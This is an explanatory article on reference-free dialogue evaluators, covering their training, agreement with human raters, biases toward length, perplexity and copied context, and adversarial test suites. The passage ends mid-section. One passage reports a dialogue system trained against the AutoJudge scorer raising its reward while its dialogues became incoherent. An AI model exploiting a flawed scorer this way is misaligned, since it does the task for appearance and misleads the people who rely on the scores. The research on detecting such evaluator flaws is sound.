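# Bias in trained reference-free dialogue evaluators and the adversarial test suites that detect it

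## Scoring a response without a reference answer

A reference-free dialogue evaluator is a program, in practice a neural network, that scores a response in a conversation based on the preceding turns, called the context. It does not compare the response with a reference answer. Researchers build such evaluators because human rating is slow and expensive, and several agree with human raters fairly well. But they can also favour features that do not make a response good, such as words copied from the context, extra length or a stock question at the end. A systematic preference of this kind is a bias. Researchers look for bias with adversarial test suites, which are sets of responses made so that the correct verdict is clear in advance and a flawed evaluator is likely to get it wrong.

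The older way to score a response is to compare it with a reference response that a person wrote for the same context. *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2020) has an example that shows why this works badly in open conversation. One speaker asks what to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The reference response is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!", while a dialogue system produced "Nah, let's do something active." Somebody else might say "Sure, which cinema?" or "Only if you pay." All four are good responses, but no two share a word. BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with its reference, gives the last three no credit.

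Comparing meanings instead of words helps only a little, because acceptable responses can differ in meaning, as a wish for exercise and a wish to see a film do. Extra reference responses also help, but Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) point out in *USR* that nobody can write out every acceptable one. They also found word overlap easy to game. A string of the ten most common tokens in one dataset, mostly words like "the" and "to", scored 25.6 on an overlap measure, 3.6 points above a trained dialogue model. When a person talks to a deployed system, there is no reference response to compare with.

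A reference-free evaluator is a function F(c, r) that assigns a single number to a response r in a context c, with higher numbers for better responses. The context is a sequence of turns u₁, …, uₙ, and the response is the next turn, uₙ₊₁. If the conversation has to draw on a supplied fact or a character profile, c can include that text. Some evaluators return values between 0 and 1 and others do not, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same evaluator.

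Four English datasets recur in the research:

- DailyDialog: 13,118 casual conversations about everyday matters.
- PersonaChat: 10,907 conversations between crowdworkers, each speaking as a character from a short profile.
- Topical-Chat: 11,319 conversations in which crowdworkers work supplied facts into their turns.
- Empathetic Dialogues: conversations in which one speaker tells of a personal experience, often an upsetting one, and the other responds.

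Trained evaluators differ mainly in what stands in for quality during training.

### Human ratings

The direct course is to collect ratings and fit a function to them. ADEM did this in 2017 but still took a reference response as input. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, removed that input. They let five dialogue systems talk to themselves for ten turns from each of 100 starting contexts, which gave 5,000 pairs of context and response, and three crowdworkers rated each response from 1 to 5. Their evaluator, AutoJudge, borrows an encoder from one of the dialogue systems to turn the context into a vector x and the response into a vector y. It then computes

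F(c, r) = (xᵀMy − α) / β

The matrix M determines which features of a context go with which features of a response, and the constants α and β map the result onto the rating scale. Training minimises the mean squared difference between F and the human rating. The drawback is that human ratings cost money and may have to be collected again for a new domain.

### Real responses against false ones

Recorded conversations already contain responses that people thought fit to give, so a training set needs only bad ones to go with them. The cheapest bad response is a random negative, a response taken from another conversation. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a network on this contrast with about 1.45 million samples from the Chinese forum Douban. RUBER as a whole blends two scores, one of which needs a reference response. The other, the unreferenced part, reads only the previous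 turn and the response, and its output lies between 0 and 1. For each real pair, training draws a random negative r⁻ and computes the loss

J = max{0, Δ − F(c, r) + F(c, r⁻)}

The margin Δ is the amount by which the real response's score should exceed the random one's. If Δ is 0.5, a real response scored 0.8 and a random one scored 0.6 give a loss of 0.3, and training pushes the two scores apart. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

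The retrieval part of USR uses the same contrast. Mehri and Eskenazi fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify a response r to a context c as the true one (y = 1) or a random one (y = 0), and they use the probability P(y = 1 | c, r) as the score. They expected this training to lower the scores of bland responses too. "I don't know" fits so many contexts that it appears both as a true response and as a random one, so the classifier can do little better than assign it a probability of 0.5. However, a random response usually concerns a different subject from the context, so the classifier can often identify the true response from shared words alone.

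Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, trained MAUDE on a wider range of bad responses. Some are real responses with their words shuffled, dropped or repeated. Others are well formed but don't fit the conversation, such as a random response, a random output of a response generator, or a random back-translation (a paraphrase made by translating a response into another language and back). The back-translation of the correct response counts as good, so that training also includes the right meaning in other words. MAUDE encodes each turn separately, runs a recurrent network over the sequence of turns, and compares the resulting context vector with the response vector. Training pushes the score towards 1 for good responses and towards 0 for bad ones, but the trained score falls more for some kinds of bad response than for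 others. On PersonaChat conversations outside the training set, repeating words in the real response lowered the score by 0.87, while replacing it with a random one lowered the score by only 0.29.

### Likelihood under a language model

A language model assigns each word a probability given other words, and a response full of improbable words is often a bad one. Scoring responses this way requires no false responses. The second part of USR hides the words of the response one at a time and sums the log-probabilities that RoBERTa gives them based on the context and the rest of the response. USR does not divide this sum by the number of words, so every extra word moves it in the same direction.

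Pang and colleagues take an average instead. Their coherence score comes from GPT-2, a language model that predicts text from left to right, after fine-tuning on DailyDialog. For a response of T words the raw score is

(1/T) Σ log P(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

The raw score is negative and has no lower limit. Pang and colleagues therefore find the 5th percentile of the raw scores in the dataset, raise any lower score to that value, and rescale so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and a raw score of 0 becomes 1. If the 5th percentile is −6, a raw score of −3 becomes 0.5 and a raw score of −8 becomes 0.

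USR combines the scores from its parts into one number. Mehri and Eskenazi asked people to rate responses on five qualities and overall, fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the other five, and then applied it to the automatic scores. They describe USR as unsupervised, which is true of its parts, but the weights that combine the parts come from human ratings.

### Votes and replies on Reddit

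Social media offers human reactions in enormous numbers, if not exactly judgments of quality. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, took three measures from Reddit threads. Width is the number of direct replies to a comment, Depth is the length of the longest exchange that follows it, and Updown is its upvotes minus its downvotes. All three depend heavily on luck, since an early comment in a popular forum attracts more attention than a better one elsewhere. So Gao and colleagues compared only comments that answer the same context, that appeared within an hour of each other, and whose feedback differs by more than a set threshold. DialogRPT, a family of models based on GPT-2, learned from 133 million pairs in all. Each model outputs a number h(c, r), and for a pair with more feedback on r⁺ than on r⁻ the loss is

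−log [ exp h(c, r⁺) / (exp h(c, r⁺) + exp h(c, r⁻)) ]

The loss shrinks as h(c, r⁺) rises above h(c, r⁻). At scoring time, a sigmoid maps h to a value between 0 and 1.

Two further models learned to separate human responses from random ones and from machine-generated ones. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, write out the full combination:

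F(c, r) = (Updown + 0.48 Depth − 0.5 Width) × 0.5 (Human-vs-random + Human-vs-machine)

Gao and colleagues fitted the weights in the first bracket to human choices between 1,000 pairs of machine-generated responses. They interpret the negative weight on Width as a penalty for responses that address too broad an audience. But Width and Depth correlate at 0.86 in the Reddit data, so the two terms partly cancel. They also noticed that question marks and words like "why" and "how" went with longer exchanges, and "lol" and "awesome" with shorter ones.

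### Yes-or-no questions

UniEval, from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, is a single model that scores several qualities of a text. Each quality becomes a question, for instance whether the response is coherent with the context, and the score is the share of probability that falls on "Yes":

F(c, r) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

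If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. UniEval's underlying language model, T5, first trains on 185,523 yes-or-no items from other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a sentence is acceptable English. It then trains on 30,000 examples for each quality. Half are human-written texts, used as good examples, and half are the same texts damaged by a rule, used as bad ones. In summarization, another of UniEval's tasks, the rule for fluency repeats, deletes or shuffles a stretch of words.

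For dialogue, UniEval learns to score coherence first, then naturalness, then groundedness (the use of a supplied fact), and finally engagingness. Each step reuses some examples from earlier steps so that new training doesn't erase earlier learning. For engagingness, UniEval departs from the formula by adding up the scores of individual sentences, so a response with more sentences can get a higher total.

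### Prompted evaluators and reward models

A prompted evaluator is a general-purpose language model that receives the context, the response and written instructions, and returns a rating. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate responses on content, grammar, relevance and overall quality, then averaged the four ratings.

A reward model learns from human choices between two responses, usually with the same loss that DialogRPT applies to votes and replies. Developers use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's outputs.

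### What the scores are for

Comparing dialogue systems by their average scores is the least demanding use of an evaluator, because errors on single responses can cancel out. Mehri and Eskenazi meant USR for choosing between versions of a model during development and warned against using it to claim that one system is better than another.

An evaluator can also choose among candidate responses, in which case each ranking determines which response is used. Deriu and Cieliebak used AutoJudge to pick the best of five systems' responses at every turn. People rated the resulting dialogues 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system, a modest gain across 100 dialogues.

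The third use is as a reward. A dialogue system generates responses, the evaluator scores them, and training changes the system to raise the scores. AutoJudge failed as a reward because the dialogues became incoherent or useless even as the total reward rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 rounds of training. Deriu and Cieliebak suspected that AutoJudge had not learned to score empty or endlessly repeated responses low because the rated examples included none. Adding artificial bad examples to its training data did not fix the problem.

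### Agreement with human raters

To validate an evaluator, researchers have people rate a sample of responses and check whether the evaluator ranks them similarly. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The five responses below come from Gao and colleagues, who published DialogRPT's feedback predictions for each as a reply to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). The evaluator score is the first bracket of the DialogRPT formula. The human ratings are invented for illustration.

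| Response | Evaluator score | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a free textbook | 0.65 | 1 | 4.3 | 2 |
| "Can you tell me how it works?" | 0.36 | 2 | 4.7 | 1 |
| "It's super useful and more and more powerful!" | 0.35 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| "Can anyone recommend a nice review paper?" | 0.26 | 4 | 3.7 | 3 |
| "Me too!" | 0.18 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 |

Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. Four of the five responses have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's τ, another common measure, compares the order of pairs. The evaluator orders eight of the ten pairs as the raters do and two the other way, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The two coefficients are not interchangeable. For GPT-4 on one set of DailyDialog ratings, Vasselli and Watanabe report a ρ of 0.70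 and a τ of 0.55. Some researchers prefer Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks.

Human raters also disagree with each other, so an evaluator's correlation with them should be compared with their correlation with one another. In Mehri and Eskenazi's data on overall quality, the average Spearman correlation between raters was 0.72 for Topical-Chat and 0.66 for PersonaChat, while USR's correlation with the human ratings was 0.42 and 0.47. RUBER's unreferenced part came closer to the level of agreement between its raters, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 for two dialogue systems, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 between raters. Pang and colleagues report 0.76 for their coherence score, well above the 0.57 between individual raters. They used ten raters, and an average of ten ratings is much steadier than a single rating. They also sampled responses across a wide range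 of quality, which makes the responses easier to rank.

Figures from different papers rest on different responses and different raters. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, put several evaluators through the same test, with 600 to 800 responses per dataset and three raters for each response. These are their Spearman correlations:

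| Evaluator | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval part | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| USR, likelihood part | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The retrieval part accounts for most of USR's performance, and on PersonaChat it does slightly better alone than the full metric. MAUDE performs worst in the comparison partly because Deriu and colleagues trained USR separately on each dataset but used the released version of MAUDE, which was trained on PersonaChat and does best on that dataset.

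Researchers sometimes correlate average scores per system instead of scores per response, which makes the results look much stronger. USR's system-level Spearman correlation was 1.0 on both Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. But USR ranked at most five sources of responses, and a random ordering of five has a 1 in 120 chance of being correct.

An evaluator that does well on one kind of conversation may do poorly on another. DialogRPT matched human choices in 79% of Gao and colleagues' pairs of machine-generated responses, but its combined score had a Spearman correlation close to zero (−0.02) with the DailyDialog ratings that Vasselli and Watanabe used.

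## What counts as bias, and what correlations show

A high correlation with human ratings does not show which features of a response an evaluator relies on. If the good responses in a sample are mostly long and the bad ones mostly short, a program that only counts words will rank them fairly well. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with quality in the usual evaluation data but not in data built to separate the two. Bias is a systematic preference for, or aversion to, responses with a spurious feature. An evaluator that marks down short responses, for example, is biased toward long ones.

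A constant error is different, although statisticians also call it bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a test in which two small language models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23.0 points higher than nine human raters did, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. Adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change the order of the responses, so a constant error alone doesn't favour one response over another.

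### Errors that are not bias

Random error raises some scores and lowers others regardless of the responses' features, and it largely cancels out over many responses, while bias remains. Repeating the measurement does not expose bias. Tiwari's LLaMA judge gave exactly the same score in three runs for 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.275 with the human average.

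Insensitivity is a failure to change the score when quality changes. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case outside dialogue. MAUVE compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones, using the vector that a language model computes at the last token of each text. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones. With vectors from GPT-2, MAUVE fell from 0.961 to 0.949 when the damage was at the start of the paragraph and to 0.005 when it was at the end. GPT-2 draws mostly on nearby words, so an early error has little effect on the vector at the last token. With vectors from RoBERTa, the score fell by about 90% or more wherever the damage was. The GPT-2 version's score hardly depends on the opening, which is different from preferring paragraphs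 with a garbled one.

He et al. also found that evaluators that reward low perplexity are biased towards frequent phrases. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It equals exp(−L), where L is the average log-probability per token, so predictable text has low perplexity. The researchers strung together common four-word sequences at random. Real paragraphs had a GPT-2 perplexity of 25.6, while strings made from the 100 most common sequences had 18.2, and strings made from the ten most common had 4.5. An evaluator that rewards low perplexity would therefore rank all this nonsense above the real text, and the more repetitive nonsense highest.

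An evaluator can also fail on data unlike what its designers had in mind. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022), in *Relevance in Dialogue*, found that the performance of existing relevance evaluators depended strongly on the dataset. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, saw a similar failure in BEGIN, a set of about 12,000 machine-generated responses that people sorted by whether a supplied text supports them. Several automatic measures gave supported responses higher scores than unsupported ones where the supplied texts averaged 27 words, but gave both kinds almost the same scores where the texts averaged 215 or 271 words. This is a serious fault, but it shows a bias only if some identifiable kind of response gets better scores as a result.

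Finally, a preference can be fair. People want relevant responses, so an evaluator should reward relevance. A natural test of fairness is whether people would still prefer a response with the feature if its other qualities stayed the same. But raters can be biased too. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, language-model judges chose the longer of two answers about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people favoured the longer answer slightly more than the models did. *EmPO* (2024) reports that length affected both human ratings of empathetic responses and the automatic scores, and that the survey design could not fully prevent this. If raters and an evaluator both prefer longer responses, their agreement cannot show whether those responses were better.

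### A formal definition

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, put the idea into formal terms. Let F(x, y) be the evaluator's score for a response y in a context x, H(x, y) the human rating, and S(x, y) some attribute such as length. Researchers normally evaluate on examples from a distribution p_eval. The attribute S is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H under p_eval but not under p_test, a carefully constructed test distribution. The evaluator F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

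1. F and H are highly correlated under p_eval but not under p_test.
2. F remains correlated with S under p_test.

Their example is a grammar checker. If p_eval contains only professionally written responses and ungrammatical nonsense, the checker will do extremely well as a judge of dialogue. Now suppose p_test contains apt and inapt responses in equal numbers, half of each group is grammatical, and raters care only about aptness. The checker's correlation with the human ratings drops to 0 while its correlation with grammar stays at 1, so both conditions hold.

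Both conditions are needed. If an evaluator's scores become random on p_test, it no longer agrees with people, but its scores do not follow any feature either, so the requirement of a remaining correlation with S excludes it. An evaluator may also keep some correlation with S on p_test and still track quality well, and the requirement that it lose agreement with people excludes that case.

This last possibility also shows how the definition is narrower than the ordinary notion of bias, under which an evaluator can agree well with people and still be biased if it shifts some scores in a predictable direction. For example, an evaluator might score responses by adding quality and length with equal weight. On a test set where the two are independent and vary equally, its score correlates at 0.71 with each. Because its correlation with quality is high, the evaluator doesn't meet the first condition,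 even though it would rank a long mediocre response above a short good one.

The definition also depends on the choice of p_test. With enough effort, one can build a test set in which almost any single attribute fails to predict quality. This is true even of relevance, if one collects relevant responses that are rude and irrelevant ones that are charming. Calling a feature spurious is therefore a claim about which comparisons matter, and that claim needs justification.

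### Three hard cases

Whether a preference for longer responses counts as bias depends on whether the extra words add information. If the question is about a film, "Good, but the last half hour dragged" is more informative than "Good", so preferring it is fair. A preference for "Good, I have to say, really quite good on the whole" over "Good" is much harder to defend. A test set that separates length from quality therefore has to include short, informative responses and long, uninformative ones.

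*OffsetBias* (2024) defines length bias as a preference for longer responses regardless of their quality. This is difficult to test because it is hard to change a response's length without changing something else. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two common methods. One is to rewrite a response at greater length, but the rewriting may also alter its fluency or style. The other is to compare many sampled responses and see whether the longer ones win, but those may also be better responses. Neither method fully establishes that the preference for length is independent of quality.

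Repeating words from the context can make a response better or worse. If one speaker says "The train gets in at 6:40, platform 2" and the other replies "6:40, platform 2, got it," the repetition is useful because it confirms that the message arrived. If someone says that her father died last week, the reply "Your father died last week" also repeats the context, but it is a much worse response. A high score for this second reply is at least a warning that the evaluator is biased towards copied context, whereas a high score for the first is no evidence of that bias.

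The definition requires a test distribution in which copying and quality are uncorrelated, so the distribution must include both useful and useless echoes. If every echo in the test set is useless, copying becomes a sign of low quality, and an evaluator that gives all repetition low scores would get every item right despite having the opposite bias.

The third case is a truthful "I don't know". In ordinary conversation data, this response is often a sign of a dull system, so a low score usually agrees with the raters. But a speaker who does not know when a bridge opened should not invent a date. Dziri and colleagues put "I don't know about that" in a separate category of generic responses, along with greetings and acknowledgements, because honest ignorance is normally better than a false claim. Yet generic responses had lower median scores than unsupported ones on the measures of word overlap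 and semantic similarity they examined. *OffsetBias* describes a related fault in models that judge answers to instructions. When a user asks for a summary but supplies no text, the sensible answer is to ask for the text, but the judges tend to prefer an answer that invents the missing content.

Whether "I don't know" is a good response can also depend on information outside the conversation. The response is evasive if the context includes a text that gives the answer. But when the context doesn't show what the speaker knows, an evaluator whose only inputs are the context and the response cannot distinguish honesty from evasion. Some errors are then unavoidable, but an evaluator that consistently scores confidently invented answers above "I don't know" is still biased.

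### Three dialogue evaluators against length and perplexity

Durmus and colleagues applied the idea to DialogRPT, MAUDE and a third trained evaluator, USL-H. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, built USL-H from separate scores for understandability (s_U), sensibleness (s_S) and likability (s_L). In its simplified form the total is

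F = α₁s_U + α₂s_S + α₃s_S s_L

The last term multiplies likability by sensibleness, so a likable response scores low on that term if it makes no sense in context. Likability can stand for different qualities, including specificity and empathy.

The study compared these evaluators with two simple measures, the length of the response and its perplexity under GPT-2, and with a combination of the two. Durmus and colleagues treat both measures as spurious because neither takes the context into account, so a good response and a bad one can have the same length and perplexity. This shows that length cannot be a complete measure of quality, but it does not show that a preference for length is always unfair, as the film example makes clear.

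They ran the evaluators with code from Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, which covers 23 evaluators and ten datasets. These are the Spearman correlations of each evaluator's scores with the human ratings and with the simple measures:

| Evaluator | Dataset | Human ratings | Length | Perplexity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 | −0.017 | 0.068 |
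| DialogRPT | Topical-Chat | 0.117 | 0.272 | −0.011 | 0.276 |
| DialogRPT | DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 | −0.182 | 0.270 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.303 | −0.089 | 0.373 | 0.137 |
| MAUDE | Topical-Chat | 0.135 | −0.191 | 0.243 | −0.148 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | −0.074 | 0.102 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
| USL-H | PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.506 | 0.092 | 0.469 |
| USL-H | Topical-Chat | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.037 | 0.355 |
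| USL-H | DailyDialog | 0.094 | −0.208 | 0.048 | −0.236 |

The main conclusion is that the evaluators' scores correlate more strongly with the spurious measures than with human ratings. The clearest example is DialogRPT on DailyDialog, whose scores have a correlation of 0.359 with length but only 0.025 with human ratings. In every row, at least one simple measure has a stronger correlation, in absolute value, than the human ratings do.

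However, the headline result is based on the best of three simple measures in each row, which gives those measures a considerable advantage. If each cell is counted separately, again ignoring sign, the simple measure has the stronger correlation in 18 of the 27 comparisons. Perplexity alone does so in only four of nine. USL-H's scores correlate less strongly with perplexity than with human ratings on all three datasets, and the gap is large on PersonaChat (0.092 against 0.496). MAUDE's scores on PersonaChat also correlate much more strongly with human ratings than with length.

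Several of the remaining cases where another correlation exceeds the human correlation mean little. USL-H on PersonaChat correlates with length at 0.506 and with human scores at 0.496, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to matter. For DialogRPT on PersonaChat and MAUDE on DailyDialog, no correlation in the row is much above 0.1 in absolute value. For USL-H on DailyDialog, the figures are negative and exceed the human correlation only in absolute value. Longer responses tended to get lower scores there, whereas the PersonaChat result suggests a preference for longer responses.

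Durmus and colleagues also tested how well length and perplexity predict human ratings. On Topical-Chat, neither measure alone beat any of the three trained evaluators, but the two combined did significantly better than all of them. On PersonaChat, USL-H came first, with the combination close behind. On DailyDialog, perplexity did about as well as USL-H. These comparisons are more straightforwardly damaging, because an evaluator with millions of parameters ought to outperform a word count and a perplexity score. But they don't show how the evaluator arrives at its scores.

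To study groundedness, the use of supplied facts, they used human judgments that Dziri and colleagues had collected on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. The simple measures were two kinds of word overlap. Coverage is the percentage of the response's words that also occur in the passage, and density is the average length of the stretches copied from it. Along with USL-H, they tested MNLI+Adv, a classifier trained on automatically altered evidence to judge whether a passage supports a response.

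| Correlation with | USL-H | MNLI+Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 0.298 | 0.373 |
| Coverage | 0.467 | 0.451 |
| Density | 0.515 | 0.514 |

All four comparisons here favour the simple measures by clear margins. Coverage and density also predicted the human judgments significantly better than either trained evaluator did. This result is more troubling for MNLI+Adv than for USL-H, because Phy and colleagues did not design USL-H to check facts. Overlap is an imperfect sign of support, since "Brooklyn joined New York" and "New York joined Brooklyn" use the same words but make different claims.

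### Correlation with length is not reliance on length

Durmus and colleagues cautiously conclude that the evaluators "may be relying upon spurious correlations". The caution is necessary because an evaluator's scores can correlate with length even if it never uses length. Suppose an evaluator measures only how specific a response is. If specificity correlates at 0.5 with length and at 0.4 with the overall human rating, the evaluator will correlate more strongly with length than with human ratings, even though it measures a real part of quality. USL-H could behave this way when its likability term measures specificity.

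The comparison is skewed further because human ratings vary from person to person, which lowers every correlation with them, whereas length is an exact count. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) warns that, because of this variation, correlations with human judgments can lead to wrong conclusions about which evaluator is better.

A partial correlation is a fairer comparison. It measures the relation between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each of them:

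r(F,H | S) = [r(F,H) − r(F,S) r(H,S)] / √[(1 − r(F,S)²)(1 − r(H,S)²)]

On PersonaChat, USL-H scores correlate at 0.496 with human ratings and at 0.506 with response length. If length and the ratings correlated at 0.4, a value assumed here for illustration, the partial correlation between USL-H and the ratings with length held fixed would be 0.37, so most of their agreement would not come from length. The partial correlation between USL-H and length with the ratings held fixed would be 0.39, so longer responses would still tend to score higher among those that people rated equally. This could be a bias, or it could reflect some real quality that the ratings captured badly.

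In the dialogue results, some correlations with length also change sign between datasets, which is evidence against a simple preference for long responses. USL-H correlates with length at 0.506 on PersonaChat, 0.359 on Topical-Chat and −0.208 on DailyDialog. MAUDE changes sign in the other direction, from −0.089 and −0.191 to 0.102. A fixed rule such as "longer is better" should produce a positive correlation on every dataset. More probably, these evaluators respond to features that correlate positively with length in one dataset and negatively in another. Of the three evaluators, only DialogRPT has a positive correlation on every dataset, so it is the best candidate for a real length preference, but this evidence is still indirect.

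A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that an evaluator ignores length. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) built a score that adds up importance weights for every short word sequence a summary shares with its source, then divides by the total for the source. The score's length penalty has almost no effect until a summary reaches about a quarter of the source's length. Below that point, every added sequence from the source raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so the formula itself depends on length. Yet when Gigant and colleagues repeated the check by Durmus and colleagues, the Spearman correlation between score and summary length was 0.28 on one set of news articles and −0.08 on a set of long government reports. On the reports, differences between the source documents probably hid the effect.

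### Data that separate the feature from quality

The definition requires a test distribution in which the feature does not predict quality, and correlations on ordinary data cannot supply one. Durmus and colleagues did not build such a distribution in dialogue for length or perplexity, but the BEGIN data come close to one for word overlap.

Dziri and colleagues divided the responses in BEGIN into low, medium and high density, according to how much they copied long stretches of the supplied text. Every measure of word overlap, semantic similarity and question answering they compared gave higher average scores to unsupported responses that copied the text heavily than to supported responses that paraphrased it. This was inevitable for the measures that count shared words. It is more informative for BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT, which use trained language models to compare meaning, and for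 Q², which generates questions from a response and checks the answers against the text. Copying also affected classifiers, which were much better at recognising supported responses when the wording was copied, but usually worse at recognising unsupported ones.

This is stronger evidence of bias than a correlation, because the responses with more of the feature were worse but scored higher. The measures still partly tracked quality. Among responses with a lot of copying, supported ones scored higher than unsupported ones, and Q² distinguished the two even among paraphrases. This partial bias falls outside the formal definition. The groups also consist of naturally occurring system outputs, so copied and paraphrased responses may differ in other ways, including length.

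Durmus and colleagues ran their separating test on 16 summarization systems that people had rated for faithfulness, meaning that a summary states only what its source supports. They counted how often two trained evaluators, FactCC and DAE, put a pair of systems in the same order as people did. They then repeated the count using only systems that scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and had a density, a measure of copying, below 30. Within this group, density could no longer be a useful guide to faithfulness. The last row of the table shows a repaired evaluator.

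| Evaluator | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the faithful, low-copying group |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| With gradient reversal | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Random guessing would get half of the pairs right. The systems in the smaller group have similar human ratings, which makes them harder to rank, but difficulty alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. FactCC and DAE fall to almost the same level as density, which suggests that they make the same mistakes. However, the drop itself shows only that they agree less with people. Durmus and colleagues report correlations with density of 0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE, but these come from the full data, not the separated group.

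The repair uses gradient reversal. An encoder turns the article and the summary into an internal representation, from which one part of the network predicts faithfulness and another predicts density. The density predictor learns to reduce its own error as usual. The encoder receives the reversed training signal from that predictor, so in effect it minimises

L_faithfulness − λ L_density

where each L is a prediction error and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The encoder thus learns to keep what helps to predict faithfulness and to discard what would reveal density. Without the density predictor, the same network ranked only 27.7% of pairs correctly in the separated group, so the repair more than doubled its accuracy there. The correlation with density fell to 0.28. Even so, 59.2% is not far above chance, and the method works only against a feature that somebody has already identified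 and can measure.

### Later checks on length

The later studies closest to a length control for dialogue evaluators concern related tasks. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a language model to score responses to written instructions and found no tendency for longer responses to get higher scores. They note that their test responses included no adversarial examples designed to reveal such a tendency. This limitation matters because a near-zero correlation can hide a length bias.

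*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to compare whole machine-generated interviews while disregarding length. In a regression, longer interviews did slightly worse, while interviews with longer individual turns did better, and turn length had the stronger effect. But the regression included no separate measure of quality, so the longer turns may simply have been better.

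Tiwari did control for length, in a study of single-turn answers and prompted evaluators. Doing so changed the correlation with human ratings from 0.275 to 0.265 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen2.5-7B, so length explains little of their agreement or disagreement with people. Their scores correlated only weakly with length (0.091 and −0.108), so it could hardly have explained much. All 300 answers also came from one small model, and half had 77 characters or fewer, so a preference for long responses had little chance to appear.

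None of these studies changed the length of a response and measured the effect on its score, but an earlier one did. *POSSCORE* (2021) presents an evaluator for conversational search based on parts of speech. Its developers doubled the length of the low-quality responses in three datasets by repeating their content. They report that this did not significantly affect POSSCORE's ability to predict which response people preferred. They compared it mainly with measures such as BLEU that need a reference response, so the result does not carry over to DialogRPT, MAUDE or USL-H. But repeating the content of a bad response cannot make it good, so an evaluator that raises the score after such an edit has made an error, and we can establish this without new human ratings.

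## How a test suite turns scores into a verdict

An adversarial test suite applies this reasoning to many responses. Each item has a context c, a starting response r, a manipulation that turns r into an adversarial response r′, and an expected change in the score. A counting rule determines which score changes count as failures. The share of failures is called the error rate, or the attack success rate in studies that call the manipulations attacks.

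Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, give an item that DialogRPT fails. Two people are planning an evening out, and one asks when they should go. The starting response is "What about six?" and the adversarial response is "OK. Let's make it," which doesn't answer the question. The score should fall, but it rises from 0.05 to 0.43. If the drop is

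d = F(c, r) − F(c, r′)

then d is −0.38 here, and the negative sign means that the worse response won.

Both responses share a context, so anything that raises or lowers every score in that context cancels out. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* suggests a similar comparison, in which an evaluator has to rank several responses to one context as human raters do. People judge more consistently when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. A test item is a ranking of two responses, and the manipulation is supposed to determine the correct order without raters. The starting response has to be reasonably good, or the manipulation can't make it much worse.

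### Lower, equal or no higher

Khalid and Lee use three expected changes:

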